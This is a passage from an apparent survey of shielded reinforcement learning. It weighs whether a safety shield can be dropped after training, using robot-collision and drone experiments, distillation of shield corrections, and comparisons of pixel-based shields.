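Researchers disagree about whether an agent still needs its shield once it has finished learning. Scarbro and colleagues write that the shield may be discarded after the agent has learned an optimal policy. But *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that the safety guarantee covers the corrected actions, so it doesn't extend to the policy alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with it.

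VSRL's theorem doesn't justify removing the shield either. It covers the policy and the shield together, and the best policy in the modified environment may still propose unsafe actions. Suppose three allowed actions lead to total rewards of 10, 6 and 2. If the shield replaces a blocked action with a random allowed one, a blocked proposal earns 6 on average, so the agent does better by proposing the best allowed action itself. If the shield always substituted the best action, a blocked proposal would earn 10 too, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it. But in states with only one allowed action, where a mistake is most likely to be fatal without the shield, the random draw always picks that action. Every proposal then has the same result, so the agent can't learn which action is safe.

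In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots behind a shield that prevented all collisions, then removed it and measured what happened. In the hardest setting, three robots cross an arena with four obstacles, and each senses only what is nearby. The researchers trained each version three times and tested each resulting policy in 100 episodes. They also tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles.

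| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

SAC is a common learning algorithm that estimates how good each action is. Behind the shield, many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, so SAC can rate them highly. The mistake only shows up once the shield is removed. In the three-robot test, all of SAC's robots reached their goals, so measuring task success alone would have missed the collisions.

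IQL learns only from the actions that the robots executed. This prevents most of the collisions, but not those that start in situations the robots never encountered. The shield keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain hardly any, and IQL doesn't learn how to get out of one.

Distillation supplies the missing examples. The researchers generate situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or to each other, compute the shield's correction for each, and train the policy to imitate it, so the robots never have to enter these situations during training. Distillation alone prevents collisions in the three-robot test, but it only copies the shield's corrections to a simple controller and can't learn to do the task better. In the 16-robot test, 92.6% of the robots reached their goals with distillation only, compared with 99.6% with IQL and distillation.

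Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far robots that control their speed directly can enter their safety margin. If the policy breaks the shield's condition by at most $\bar\nu$ at every step, a robot enters the margin by at most $\bar\nu/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the shield lets it approach an obstacle. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a policy that approaches up to 0.1 m/s too fast uses up at most 5 cm of the margin, however long it runs. A bound on the average training error limits only the probability of a collision, and only if the generated situations cover those that the robots meet later.

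Policies were also unsafe without a shield in a test with drones. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) compares flights with the safety layer active, bypassed, added only after training, and absent altogether. Both controllers that flew without the layer hit walls in more than half of their flights.

The same study shows that adding a shield late can cause problems too. With the smallest training set, the drones reached 102 goals when they had trained with the layer and 60 when the researchers added it afterwards. With larger training sets, however, they reached more goals when the layer was added afterwards. In one case, the late addition made a drone stop. Its sensor readings no longer changed, so it kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept correcting it to zero. A random replacement, as in VSRL, could break this deadlock.

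The robots in the first experiment received distances and directions, and the drones in the second received scans of their surroundings, so neither experiment used camera images. An agent that learns from pixels would also have to recognise a near-collision it had never seen. Distillation could help if the designer can produce suitable images. VSRL's detector already trains on pictures with objects pasted at known positions, and its monitor could compute which actions are safe in each picture, given the objects' speeds.

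The four pixel-based shields also differ in how much the agent learns from them. Latent shielding penalises every blocked proposal, so that the shield has to intervene less over time. VSRL relies on the random draw, from which the agent learns less. In the Atari version of approximate model-based shielding, the task policy learns from reward alone, so it avoids violations only where they lose points or end the game. The agent learns nothing from the emulator shield, which is added after training. Removing the shield restores the original agent, which overheats its gun in Assault.
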